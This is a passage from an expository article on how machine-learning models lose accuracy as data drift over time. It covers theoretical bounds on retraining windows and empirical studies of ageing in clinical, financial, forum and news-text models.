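If a few new labels are available, a learning rule can minimise a weighted average of the errors on new and old examples. With weight $\alpha$ on the new ones, this average differs from the true error on new mail by at most $(1-\alpha)(\tfrac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + \lambda)$. If $\tfrac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + \lambda$ is 10 points and $\alpha$ is 0.7, the old examples distort the result by at most 3 points. Raising $\alpha$ reduces this distortion but makes the result depend more on a small sample. Keeping some of the old data usually helps unless the new labels are plentiful or the drift is large.

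### When old labels do not cover new mail

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that, even if no email's correct label has changed, a learner without labels for the new data needs two further assumptions. The old and new inputs must be similar, and some predictor in the class must do well on both. If either assumption fails, no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed.

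Suppose all the old emails were in English and all the new ones are in French. The correct label for each email has not changed, and some filter would label both languages correctly, but the labelled English emails are not enough to identify that filter.

Now suppose the filters in the class use only an email's length, and short emails used to be personal notes but are now scams. The correct label for any given email hasn't changed, and neither has the distribution of lengths, so every filter in the class flags the same share of the old and new mail. But any length rule that worked on the old mail fails on the new.

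A popular remedy is to reweight the old examples so that they resemble the new inputs, for example by counting each newsletter five times if newsletters have become five times as common. Ben David and colleagues constructed pairs of tasks that cannot be told apart using the training data, yet reweighting greatly improves the result on one and makes it much worse on the other.

Even when an algorithm can succeed in principle, it may need an enormous amount of data. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, showed that the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how the old and new distributions are related. They also found settings in which most of those examples can be unlabelled ones from the new distribution, which are usually much cheaper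 to obtain.

### Retraining on a recent window

In Washington Irving's story, Rip van Winkle sleeps for 20 years and wakes up out of touch with the world. Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, asked how well he would do if he woke up regularly, answered one question about the current state of the world each time, and heard the correct answer before going back to sleep. The world may change between wakings, but only by a limited amount. Rip represents a learning rule that keeps retraining, so his prospects differ from those of a model that is not updated after training.

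Suppose the rule trains on the latest $n$ examples and the distribution moves by at most $\Delta$ from each example to the next. Too few examples leave the rule at the mercy of chance, which adds an error of about $\sqrt{d/n}$ when labels are noisy. Too many make the data stale, since the oldest example comes from a distribution up to $n\Delta$ away from today's. Ignoring constants, the error in excess of the best predictor in the class is about

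$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} + n\Delta.$$

The table shows the result for $d = 10$ and $\Delta = 0.000001$.

| Examples in the window | Sampling error | Staleness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0% | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| 13,600 | 2.7% | 1.4% | 4.1% |
| 100,000 | 1.0% | 10.0% | 11.0% |

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window, $n = (d/4\Delta^2)^{1/3}$, or about 13,600 examples. The excess error is then about $1.9\,(d\Delta)^{1/3}$, or 4%.

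This expression does not depend on the date. If the filter receives 1,000 labelled emails a day, the best window covers about two weeks in the first year and in the fiftieth. The distribution can move by 0.1 percentage points a day, so after a year the upper bound on a frozen filter's error has risen by 36.5 points, while the retrained filter's excess error is still about 4%. Bartlett (1992), in *Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution*, proved an upper bound that falls like $d/t$ as the first $t$ examples arrive, then settles at a level that depends only on $d$ and the rate of drift.

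The 4% is added to the error of the best predictor available at the time, and that error may also rise, as it did for the newsletter that 40% of customers came to dislike. The calculation also assumes that correct labels arrive immediately. If they arrive 30 days late, the data are out of date by up to 3 more percentage points.

Because $\Delta$ measures the drift per example, collecting labels more often reduces it. With eight times as many labelled emails a day, $\Delta$ falls to an eighth and the excess error halves, to about 2%. The best window then contains four times as many emails but covers half as many days.

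Total variation distance would again count harmless changes such as the date line. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, replaced it with *discrepancy*, the largest change in the average loss of any predictor in the class. They proved that the excess error is at most

$$3\left(\frac{C + C'}{2}\right)^{2/3}(d\Delta)^{1/3} + \Delta,$$

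where $C$ depends on the hypothesis class and $C'$ on how certain one wants to be. The table corresponds to $C + C' = 1$. If the sum were 4, the best window would be about 34,000 examples and the excess error about 10%, so the 4% shows only the general size of the effect. The way the error depends on $d$ and $\Delta$ is more reliable than the percentage itself.

### How much better a retrained model could be

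No method can improve on the cube root in general. Barve and Long (1996), in *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions*, showed that a learner can achieve an excess error of $\varepsilon$ on every sequence of noisy data only if the drift per example, $\Delta$, is at most of order $\varepsilon^3/d$. The excess error it can guarantee is therefore at least of order $(d\Delta)^{1/3}$.

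Without noise, a retrained model can do much better, because the error due to chance is only about $d/n$ instead of $\sqrt{d/n}$. With $d$ and $\Delta$ as before, the best window shrinks to about 3,200 examples and the error to about $2\sqrt{d\Delta}$, or 0.6%. Helmbold and Long achieved an error of this order, up to a logarithmic factor, by choosing the predictor that disagrees with the fewest recent examples. *Tracking a Drifting Concept in a Changing Environment* (1998) gives a method for when both the inputs and the correct labels drift, and its error is also within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

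Helmbold and Long proved that for linear classifiers in $n$ dimensions, no algorithm can keep its error below $\varepsilon$ if the drift exceeds a constant times $\varepsilon^2/n$. They explained this lower bound with a water truck on a dusty road. The truck is either spraying or empty, with equal probability. Every minute somebody picks a random point on the road, and a forecaster has to predict whether it is wet. Points ahead of the truck are dry. For the first point picked behind the truck, the forecaster has a 50% chance of being right, however much computing power it has. That point reveals whether the truck is spraying, so later points behind the truck are easy to predict. With $n$ trucks on $n$ roads, an adversary can make these unpredictable first points frequent enough to prove the bound.

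Computing time matters when the labels are moderately noisy. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies linear classifiers with a margin when each label may be flipped with some probability below one half, which can vary from input to input. With unlimited computing time, the excess error depends on drift only through $\Delta^{1/2}$, as it does without noise. The paper gives a fast algorithm whose bound depends on $\Delta^{1/3}$ instead, and proves that no fast algorithm can do fundamentally better if a widely used conjecture about computational hardness is true. For $\Delta = 0.000001$, these terms are 0.001 and 0.01, before constants and the effect of the margin.

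All of these windows depend on $\Delta$, which nobody knows in practice. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) solves this problem for data without noise. Its rule extends the window into the past as long as some predictor in the class makes only about $d$ mistakes on the data in the window, up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee allows the rate of drift to vary and permits occasional sudden jumps.

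Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, give a method for choosing how many recent examples to use when the data are noisy. It starts with a window containing only the latest example and tries to double it repeatedly. Before doubling a window of $r$ examples, it compares each predictor's average loss on those examples with its average loss on the latest $2r$. If the largest difference is small enough to be due to chance, the window doubles; otherwise it stays at $r$. Suppose a newsletter turned into spam 5,000 emails ago. The windows up to 4,096 emails contain only mail from after the change, but the window of 8,192 also contains 3,192 older emails. If the change is large enough to stand out from the noise, the algorithm stops at 4,096.

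The method works without estimating the drift, which is often impossible with one example from each date. Any drift too small for the comparison to detect can't add much more error than chance already does. Mazzetto and Upfal proved that the resulting error is within a constant factor of what the best window would give, and that without drift the algorithm uses nearly all the data or at least half of it. The constant is large, since the proof multiplies the sampling error by 21, and for some classes the comparison requires a lot of computation.

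### If the future may be anything

These guarantees all depend on a limit to drift. Helmbold and Long point out that without one, an adversary can change the correct answers at random. If a coin toss before each email decides whether every email now counts as spam or none does, no learning rule can expect to be right more than half the time. Retraining every minute would not help, because past tosses contain no information about the next one.

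The *no-free-lunch theorems*, which the computer scientist David Wolpert published in the 1990s, extend this to an average over all possible worlds. Suppose a filter has to classify three emails that were not in its training sample. There are eight possible combinations of correct labels. Whatever labels the filter assigns, it gets all three right in one of the eight cases, two right in three cases, one right in three cases and none right in one. Its average accuracy over the eight cases is 50%, whether it has been right about every previous email, has been wrong about every one, or guesses at random.

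The theorem shows that no learning rule is better than all others in every conceivable world, and that training data cannot justify a prediction without some assumption linking them to new cases. It does not show that learning fails in our world. Giving all eight cases equal weight means assuming that each label is an independent coin toss. If email were like that, a filter would get at least 95 of 100 new emails right only about once in $10^{22}$ attempts. Real filters routinely reach that accuracy, so equal weights describe email very poorly.

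This reply relies on past experience, and the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued that experience cannot settle the matter. We expect bread to nourish us tomorrow because it has done so before, but this assumes that the future will resemble the past. We cannot justify that assumption by saying it has worked so far, because that argument relies on the same assumption. Hume's *problem of induction* has no generally accepted solution. It applies equally to farming, physics and software, so it gives no special reason to distrust machine learning.

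The no-free-lunch theorem also does not imply that models decline with age. Averaged over all possible worlds, a filter's accuracy on unseen emails is 50% both the day after training and ten years later, so a filter trained yesterday does no better than an old one. Old models are worse than new ones only if recent data are more informative than old data. That is an assumption about how the world changes, and it is also why retraining works.

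Learning is also possible under some conditions between slow drift and complete freedom to change the data. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) examines adversaries that may change the data at every step but must choose from a restricted set of distributions. For some hypothesis classes, including linear classifiers, a single learner can learn under every restriction that makes learning possible, without knowing in advance which one applies.

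A limit on how fast the data drift does not determine the direction of the drift. An engineer who could predict the direction could adjust a model before the new data arrived. *Temporal Generalization* (Madaan, Chopra and Cho, 2025) tested this idea with several methods on news articles, academic papers, satellite images and yearbook photos. The methods treated a model's successive updates as points on a path and either averaged them or extended the path into the future. None consistently did better than the most recent model.

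## Do ordinary prediction models lose accuracy with age?

How fast real data drift, and how much this degrades a particular model, can't be determined from theory alone and has to be measured. *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) provides the best-known figure. It tested models on dated records from four fields and observed degradation in 91% of cases. These were conventional models, which predict a number from a row in a table, such as a flight's delay from details of the flight.

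### Twenty thousand simulated deployments

Of the 32 datasets, 15 recorded departure delays at US airports. Another 11 recorded the share prices of large US companies, and the models predicted the next day's closing price. Four came from a hospital's outpatient facilities, and the models predicted how long a patient's examination would be delayed. The other two contained weather records from Basel, Switzerland, for predicting the next day's temperature or humidity.

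Vela and colleagues trained four kinds of model on each of 32 datasets, which gave 128 pairs of model and dataset. The first was ridge regression, a linear method that multiplies each input by a fixed weight and penalizes large weights. The second was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The third was gradient boosting, which also uses trees but builds them one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. The fourth was a simple neural network.

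For each pair, they simulated 20,000 deployments. A simulation picked a random launch date $t_0$, trained the model on the year before it, and tested the model on data from a random number of days $dT$ later. The model's age could reach half the length of the dataset, or about five years for the weather records. The result of each simulation was the relative error

$$E_{\mathrm{rel}} = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(t_0 + dT)}{\mathrm{MSE}(t_0)},$$

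where MSE is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between forecasts and outcomes. A relative error of 2 means that a typical forecast is off by about 41% more than at launch. How serious that is depends on the starting point. All the models initially accounted for between 70% and 90% of the variation in outcomes. If the variation stays the same, doubling the squared error reduces 90% to 80%, but 70% to 40%.

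Some models got worse gradually, with occasional reversals. Others stayed accurate for a long time before their errors rose steeply. A neural network that predicted the weather in Basel was accurate for about a year and then deteriorated rapidly, while ridge regression on the same data stayed about as accurate as at launch for several years. The accuracy of one model of patient delays also barely changed over several years, although the delays gradually got shorter and included extreme values.

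In other cases, the median error stayed fairly low but the spread widened, so at the same age, a model launched on one date might still do well while a model launched on another did badly. An average over all launches would hide this variation.

At some airports and clinics, errors also rose and fell in a 365-day cycle, even though the delays themselves showed no obvious seasonal pattern. The errors of the weather neural network had stronger cycles and higher peaks when it was trained on three months of data instead of a full year. This is expected, because a model trained only on summer data should do worst in winter and improve as the next summer approaches. A model can therefore be more accurate at twelve months old than at six.

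### What the 91% counts

Of 128 pairs, 91% is 116 or 117. Vela and colleagues do not say how large or lasting an increase in error had to be to count as degradation. They use a threshold only in a separate analysis of two datasets, where a model counts as accurate while its relative error is below 2. The missing criterion matters because errors also fluctuate by chance. If any increase in the median counted, about half of the pairs would qualify even if the data never drifted, whereas 91% would be alarming if the error had to double and stay there.

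The 128 pairs are also not independent, because storms and airline schedules affect many airports at once, and share prices tend to rise and fall together. Airports and shares account for 104 of the pairs. If all of those degraded, only 12 or 13 of the 24 clinic and weather pairs had to degrade to bring the total to 91%, so nearly half of the clinic and weather models could have held up. Running 20,000 simulations per pair doesn't make the pairs independent, because the simulations all reuse the same few years of data.

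If a share price doubles and a model's forecasts are off by the same percentage as before, its mean squared error quadruples. Unless the errors are rescaled, the model appears to have got worse, although an investor would see no loss of accuracy. Tree-based models, however, do lose accuracy when prices rise above the range in their training data. A random forest averages outcomes from that data, so one trained only on prices between \$50 and \$60 cannot forecast more than \$60. When the price reaches \$100, its forecast is at least \$40 too low, even if the price rose smoothly. A model that predicts the daily percentage change avoids this problem.

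As the 91% figure spread, some articles generalized it. *91% of ML Models Degrade in Time* (2023), a post by the monitoring-software company NannyML, attributed the figure to one experiment in its opening sentence. But Towards Data Science's *91% of ML Models Degrade in Time* and Fiddler AI's *91% of ML Models Degrade Over Time* presented it as a finding about machine-learning models in general.

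### Is ageing separate from drift?

Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing is a distinct phenomenon, which drift can trigger but not fully explain. They argue that launching the models at random dates minimised the effect of drift in the data. But each test used data from after the model's training, so any drift since training affected the result.

Suppose the average delay at a clinic rises by 2 minutes a year, individual delays vary around the average with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, and a model always predicts the average from the time of its launch. After one year its forecast is 2 minutes too low, whether it was launched in 2012 or in 2016. At an age of $a$ years, the mean squared error is $4 + (2a)^2$, so

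$$E_{\mathrm{rel}} = \frac{4 + 4a^2}{4} = 1 + a^2.$$

The relative error is 1.25 after six months, 2 after one year, 5 after two and 10 after three. Random launch dates keep one unusual year from dominating the results, but they don't change this curve. The example also shows that errors can seem to explode after growing little at first, even when the data drift at a steady rate.

The researchers also excluded datasets with abrupt changes in the target, the quantity being predicted. The remaining datasets could still contain gradual drift or concept drift, which is a change in how the target depends on the inputs. Suppose an airport's delays used to come mainly from morning fog, but after a schedule change they come mainly from evening congestion. The average delay could stay the same, and a chart of daily delays would look normal, but a model that relied on the time of day would now be wrong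 about most flights.

Vela and colleagues fitted a new ridge regression to each three-month period of waiting-time data and found that the weights for a patient's age and sex changed in size and sometimes in sign. If the changes are more than noise from small samples, they show concept drift, because the relation between inputs and waiting times was changing. Vela and colleagues present them as a warning that a model that was fair at launch can become biased as it ages, but the weights come from a series of newly trained models rather than one ageing model.

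The comparison between models is much more convincing. Ridge regression and the neural network had the same weather data, and only the neural network deteriorated badly. The settings, the amount of training data and even the random seed could also make a large difference. Drift alone therefore doesn't determine how fast a model declines. It is still necessary for a frozen model to decline, because the model's risk cannot change while the distribution of its data stays the same. Two models that are equally accurate at launch may differ greatly in accuracy two years later, which is a good reason to test candidates on data from several later dates before choosing one.

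### Ranking patients and estimating their risk

Researchers have used many years of dated hospital records to test models that estimate a patient's risk of death or illness. These studies usually measure ranking and calibration separately. They measure how well a model ranks patients by risk with the *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (AUROC, ROC-AUC or AUC). This is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who went on to have the illness than to one who did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Calibration is how closely the estimated risks match the actual rates of illness. The AUROC doesn't measure calibration, so if a model doubled all of its risk estimates, for example from 5% to 10% and from 20% to 40%, its AUROC would stay the same.

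In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Davis, Lasko and colleagues trained seven models to predict which patients would suddenly lose kidney function while in hospital. They trained the models on admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003, then tested them on admissions from the following nine years. All seven kept their ability to rank patients by risk, with AUROCs of around 0.75, but they overestimated the risk. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, a review of such studies, notes that the share of patients with acute kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the period. A model that still predicted 7.7% on average would overestimate the number of cases by about 24%.

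The overestimation grew in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest and the neural network. In the Basel weather example, the linear model lost less accuracy over time than the neural network, so neither type seems more durable in general.

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* gives a more extreme example: EuroSCORE, a formula for estimating the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. In 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, its average estimate rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The formula was fixed, so its average estimate could rise only because the patients' recorded characteristics had changed. By the end, the average estimate was 2.7 times the actual mortality. A hospital where 5% of patients died would have seemed to perform well against the formula's estimate, although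 its mortality was nearly twice the average.

A simple model of risk shows why ranking can survive when calibration doesn't. Many medical formulas have the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \cdots,$$

where $p$ is the risk, the $x$'s describe the patient, and $p/(1-p)$ is the odds. If better care halves every patient's odds of dying, only $a$ changes. A patient with an estimated risk of 40% now really has a risk of 25%, and one with an estimate of 10% has a risk of about 5%. Every estimate is too high, but the order of the patients is still correct, and adjusting one number repairs the formula. If the $b$'s change, the order can be wrong too, and no adjustment of $a$ will fix it.

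*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* calls these two cases level drift and structural drift. The study compared different periods between 2010 and 2020 in a registry of intensive-care patients from Silesia, Poland. After adjustment for other factors, 15 of 37 associations between a patient's characteristics and death differed significantly between periods. A model built on the early data could still rank later patients by risk, and it mainly overestimated the general level of risk. The paper's explanation is that the changes partly cancelled out. If one risk factor becomes more important and another less so, a patient who has both may have much the same total risk. Finding many changed associations is therefore poor evidence that a model has failed.

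### When the total matters

Even a small error in the level of predicted risk can matter a great deal when a hospital adds up the predictions. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) studied a gradient-boosting model that predicts whether a hospital will admit an emergency department patient, using information recorded when the patient arrives. The sum of the predicted probabilities forecasts how many beds the hospital will need. The researchers developed the model on 133,814 visits to one hospital in the Perth area of Western Australia in 2016 and 2017, then tested it unchanged every quarter until the end of 2023.

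The model's ranking of patients did not get worse on average. Its AUROC was 0.860 on the original data and averaged 0.875 over the next six years, with a range of 0.844 to 0.887. But the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies grew from 1.2 to 4.7 percentage points, and the bed forecast was off by an average of 7.4 beds a day. That is roughly 12% of the department's daily admissions, which were a little over 60 out of about 208 visits. The forecast is the sum of the patients' predicted probabilities, so small errors add up unless errors in the opposite direction cancel them. Overestimating or underestimating every patient's probability by 3.6 percentage points is enough to miss by 7.4 beds.

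Performance fell mainly between 2020 and 2022, and was worst in the first quarter of 2022, when Western Australia had its first major wave of COVID-19. The patients' recorded complaints had changed considerably. Williams and colleagues trained a second program to tell the original visits from the later ones, and it reached an AUROC of 0.701, so the two sets differed noticeably but still overlapped a great deal. The frozen model's average AUROC rose anyway, perhaps because the later patients were easier to tell from one another. A rising AUROC therefore does not show that a model is as good as a new one would be.

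Poorer calibration doesn't always affect decisions. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* tested models for kidney injury, sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and delirium in several hospitals. It found no significant change in AUROC over the years, and calibration shifted only for sepsis and delirium. These shifts made no difference to the models' clinical usefulness, measured by weighing correctly flagged patients against false alarms. A doctor who acts on every risk above 20% would make the same decision whether a patient's estimate was 50% or 60%.

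In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, Zhao, Shu and colleagues (2026) found that ten-year-old data could still be useful. Using records from 15 public hospitals in Hong Kong, they trained a separate model on each year from 2008 to 2017 to predict which intensive-care patients would die, then tested all ten on patients from 2018. Every model had an AUROC above 0.85. The model trained on 2008 data scored 0.852, and the best, trained on 2013 data, scored 0.881. If the age of the data were the main influence, the 2017 model should have scored highest. The quality of the records or chance differences between years may have mattered more.

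Hong Kong's hospitals have also used an older scoring system, APACHE IV, since 2007. In the same study it still ranked patients well, with an AUROC of 0.875, but it is known to have overestimated deaths there between 2008 and 2018. Its developers used American data, so it may have overestimated deaths in Hong Kong from the start.

### When the records change

Ranking ability can also collapse for reasons unrelated to the patients. In 2008, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced the software that recorded measurements in its intensive-care units. The code for heart rate changed from 211 to 220045. A model that used only the old codes would then process heart rate and every other measurement as missing.

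*Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) studied 21,877 stays in these units between 2001 and 2012. Its models used the first 24 hours of measurements to predict whether a patient would die in intensive care. One set of models received 181 measurements under their original codes. Medical experts combined the codes into 68 groups for another set, so that heart rate, for example, was the same input before and after the switch. The table gives the largest drop in AUROC between the first test year and any later one.

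| Model | Original codes | Grouped by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM, a neural network for sequences | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D, a neural network for sequences with gaps | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Nestor and colleagues retrained these models every year on all earlier data, so the models were never more than about a year old. Grouping the codes prevented most of the loss of accuracy, and other changes in the data or in medical practice probably contributed to the rest. A model's age is therefore a poor guide to how well it works, since a one-year-old model can fail because of new software and a model from 2003 can still rank patients as well as it did at first.

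The usual way of testing models would have missed much of this. Researchers often shuffle records from all years before dividing them into training and test data, so a model is trained and tested on data from the same period. In such a test, the random forest with the original codes had an AUROC of 0.82, but it averaged only 0.76 on years after its training data. With the grouped codes, the figures were almost the same, at 0.86 and 0.85.

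The worst medical result comes from *AI Gone Astray* (Yang, Karstens and colleagues, 2022), which imitated the approaches of two companies, Epic and Dascena, to test how well commercial sepsis warning systems age. One neural network, which used the same kinds of input as Epic's system, fell from an AUROC of 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade, barely better than guessing. But only some of the paper's models got worse, and this was the most striking case. The network was also a replica, not the commercial product itself.

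### Comparing old models with new ones

An old model's error can also rise because the task has become harder, as with the newsletter that divided a mail provider's customers. Testing an old and a new model on the same data separates this from ageing. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) turns this comparison into a measure of ageing. For a model trained $\Delta$ years before the test year $t$, the loss is

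$$\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_t - \mathrm{AUC}_{t-\Delta}}{\mathrm{AUC}_t - 0.5},$$

averaged over all available test years. Here $\mathrm{AUC}_t$ is the score of a model trained on data from year $t$, $\mathrm{AUC}_{t-\Delta}$ is the score of the older one, and both scores come from patients in year $t$. The denominator is the new model's advantage over guessing. If the new model scores 0.80 and the old one 0.77, the old model has lost 10% of that advantage.

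The published averages allow a rough version of this calculation for three settings. In the one outside medicine, Rahman and Tabassum used records of 1.35 million loans to test a model that predicts which borrowers will default. They trained it on loans from before 2010 and left it unchanged until 2018.

| Setting | Older model | Newer model | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions in Perth, 2018–2023 | 0.875 (data to 2017) | 0.892 (retrained quarterly) | 4% |
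| Deaths in intensive care in Hong Kong, 2018 | 0.852 (data from 2008) | 0.881 (data from 2013) | 8% |
| Loan defaults, 2010–2018 | 0.608 (data to 2009) | 0.661 (retrained yearly) | 33% |

Compared with a newer model tested on the same patients, the Perth model did lose some accuracy, even though its AUROC rose. The loan model lost a much larger share of its advantage over guessing, and its ranking got gradually worse after 2012. That share is large partly because even the newer loan model was not much better than guessing, so a drop of 0.053 was a third of the newer model's advantage.

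These figures may also overstate the effect of age, because the retrained model in Perth learned from all earlier visits and so had more examples as well as more recent ones. A fairer test would train both models on the same number of examples.

### A forum where a year was too long

The steepest decline comes from a setting where fashions change quickly. In *From Competition to Collaboration*, Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat (2026) adapted BERT, a language model from 2018, to predict which questions on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange would attract many views, for use in a simulation with real data from the network. Using questions from late April to late July 2024, they trained the model to distinguish the 40% with the most views from the 40% with the fewest, leaving out the middle fifth. They then tested it every week for a year on new questions about programming, mathematics,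 the Ubuntu operating system, English and the typesetting software LaTeX.

The ROC-AUC, here the probability that the program ranks a popular question above an unpopular one, started at about 0.76. After 52 weeks without retraining, it was below 0.45, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from random ranking.

Fono and colleagues attribute the decline to changes in the questions' wording and topics and in users' behaviour. Several of their examples of questions with many views in May 2025 are about new AI tools. One is about servers for MCP, a standard for connecting chatbots to other software, which was released after the training data ended. Unfamiliar topics can explain a fall towards 0.5, because a program without useful information does no better than guessing. For the score to fall below 0.5 other than by chance, some features that used to be associated with popularity must have become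 associated with unpopularity. Chance is an unlikely explanation if the test included several thousand questions a week, because random variation would then rarely move the score more than about 0.015 from 0.5.

A copy that the researchers retrained every quarter mostly scored between 0.65 and 0.70, so popularity was still fairly predictable from recent examples. The frozen program had lost more than 100% of its advantage over guessing, by the measure used for the hospitals and loans, which means it was doing worse than guessing.

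## Text and image models tested on later data

The Stack Exchange test followed one frozen model through a year of new questions. A more complete design trains copies of a model on data up to different dates and scores every copy on data from every period. The scores form a grid, with a row for each training date and a column for each test date. Reading down a column compares old and new models on the same test, so that a harder test isn't mistaken for a decline in the older model, while a row still shows how a single model does on later data.

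In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021), Luu, Khashabi and colleagues filled in such grids for eight tasks. They trained each copy of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, on a single period. In one task, the model classified US politicians as Republicans or Democrats from a single tweet. The table gives its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A perfect score is 100, and guessing would score about 50.

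| Training tweets | Score on 2015 tweets | Score on 2020 tweets |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 91.4 | 48.4 |
| 2020 | 45.8 | 78.0 |

The older model's score fell by 43 points on the 2020 tweets, to the level of guessing. The newer model scored only 78.0 on the same tweets, so the age of the training data accounts for about 30 of the 43 points. The newer model did just as badly on tweets from 2015 as the older model did on tweets from 2020, so a mismatch between training and test dates hurts performance in both directions. Part of the mismatch was label shift, since Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015 and the reverse was true by 2020. The presidency had also changed parties, so criticism of the president may have indicated opposite parties in the two years.

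### Predicting later news

A language model gives a probability to every possible next word. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the $i$-th word that actually appeared, its *perplexity* on a text of $N$ words is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that gives each word that actually comes next a probability of 5% has a perplexity of 20, the same as if it were picking at random from 20 words.

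Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, trained language models on text up to September 2017 and tested them on text from 2018 and 2019. They compared each model with a control trained on the same amount of text, some of it from the test period, because some months' articles are harder to predict than others. The models trained only on older text had higher perplexity than their controls, by 6% on one collection of news, 8% on summaries of scientific papers and 16% on a larger news collection. A 16% rise means that the probability of a typical correct word was about 14% lower. The gap between the models and their controls widened over the two years.

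These percentages depend partly on how much of the control's training text came from the test period. That share was 35% in the larger news collection and 6% in the smaller one, which probably explains much of the difference between 16% and 6%.

A model with 60% more parameters had a lower perplexity overall, but its disadvantage grew just as fast, and by late 2019 it was doing worse than the smaller control. Names and numbers caused the most trouble, and performance worsened faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle topics. For words that had recently become common, such as "Novichok", the older model's perplexity was about 110, compared with 22 for all words. Without retraining, its perplexity fell from 695 at such a word's first appearance in an article to 76 at the second, if the first was still within the text the model could use.

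Madaan and colleagues found a larger gap. They trained two sizes of Google's T5 language model, with 70 million and 770 million parameters, to predict and to summarise news from 2012 to 2016. They tested each month's version on the following 12 months. On summaries, a model trained once, in January 2012, had a perplexity about 30% higher than one updated every month.

This comparison probably overstates the effect of age. Each monthly version started from the previous month's parameters, so the updated model had learned from many more articles as well as more recent ones. Lazaridou and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the amount of text equal. In another test by Madaan and colleagues, which used yearly updates, the smaller T5 had an average perplexity of 7.58 over the two years after training and 7.66 in the second year alone. That implies a rise of only about 2% from the first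 year to the second.

### From political tweets to restaurant reviews

Among Luu and colleagues' eight tasks, scores fell fastest on the political tweets, by an average of 7.7 points for each step between the training and test periods. The drop was 5.5 points per step when the model had to identify which of three news organisations had published an article. It was only 1.0 point when the model had to decide whether a name in a tweet belonged to a person, an organisation or a place. Tweets change quickly, but this affects recognising a person's name much less than recognising a party.

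A model trained on restaurant reviews from 2014 to predict customers' star ratings did almost as well on reviews from 2019, scoring 58.3, as on reviews from 2014, where it scored 58.6. The vocabulary of the reviews had also changed little.

Larger estimates often come from *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a collection of tests for images, text and medical records. Yao, Choi and colleagues trained models on the earlier part of each dataset, then compared their scores on examples from the same period left out of training with their scores on later data. The figures below are percentages of correct answers, except those for deaths in hospital, which are AUROC multiplied by 100.

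| Task | Training period | Later data | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex of a student in a US yearbook photo | 98.0 | 79.5 | 18.5 |
| Land use in a satellite image | 58.1 | 54.1 | 4.0 |
| Return to hospital within 15 days | 73.0 | 61.3 | 11.7 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 18.0 |
| Topic of a news headline | 79.4 | 70.4 | 9.0 |
| Subject of a scientific paper, from its title | 53.8 | 45.9 | 7.8 |

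Yao and colleagues report an average drop of 20%, but the scores in the table, which come from ordinary training, imply about 15%. Neither figure measures how common decline is, because the researchers included a dataset only if models did substantially worse on its later part. The collection is useful for comparing remedies, and none of the 12 alternatives to ordinary training was consistently better.

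The results also depend on which dates are used for training and testing. The yearbook model in the table learned from photos taken before 1970 and was tested on photos from the following decades. Its accuracy did not fall steadily, and models did better on photos from 1991 to 1996 than on those from 1981 to 1986. When Madaan and colleagues updated a yearbook model every year and tested each version on the next ten years, its average accuracy was 92.6%.

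### Do the most accurate models fade fastest?

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, compared different types of neural network over longer periods. They used yearbook photos from 1905 to 2013, Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, and scientific papers from 2000 to 2025, with about 20 models for each. Each model trained on everything up to a cutoff, then faced data from every period. If $M_{ij}$ is the score in period $j$ of a model trained through period $i$, its *decay* is

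$$\text{average of } M_{ii} \; - \; \text{average of } M_{ij} \text{ over all } j > i.$$

This subtracts the average score on later periods from the average score on the last period of training. Holzinger and Colletti call the full grid a *drift matrix*.

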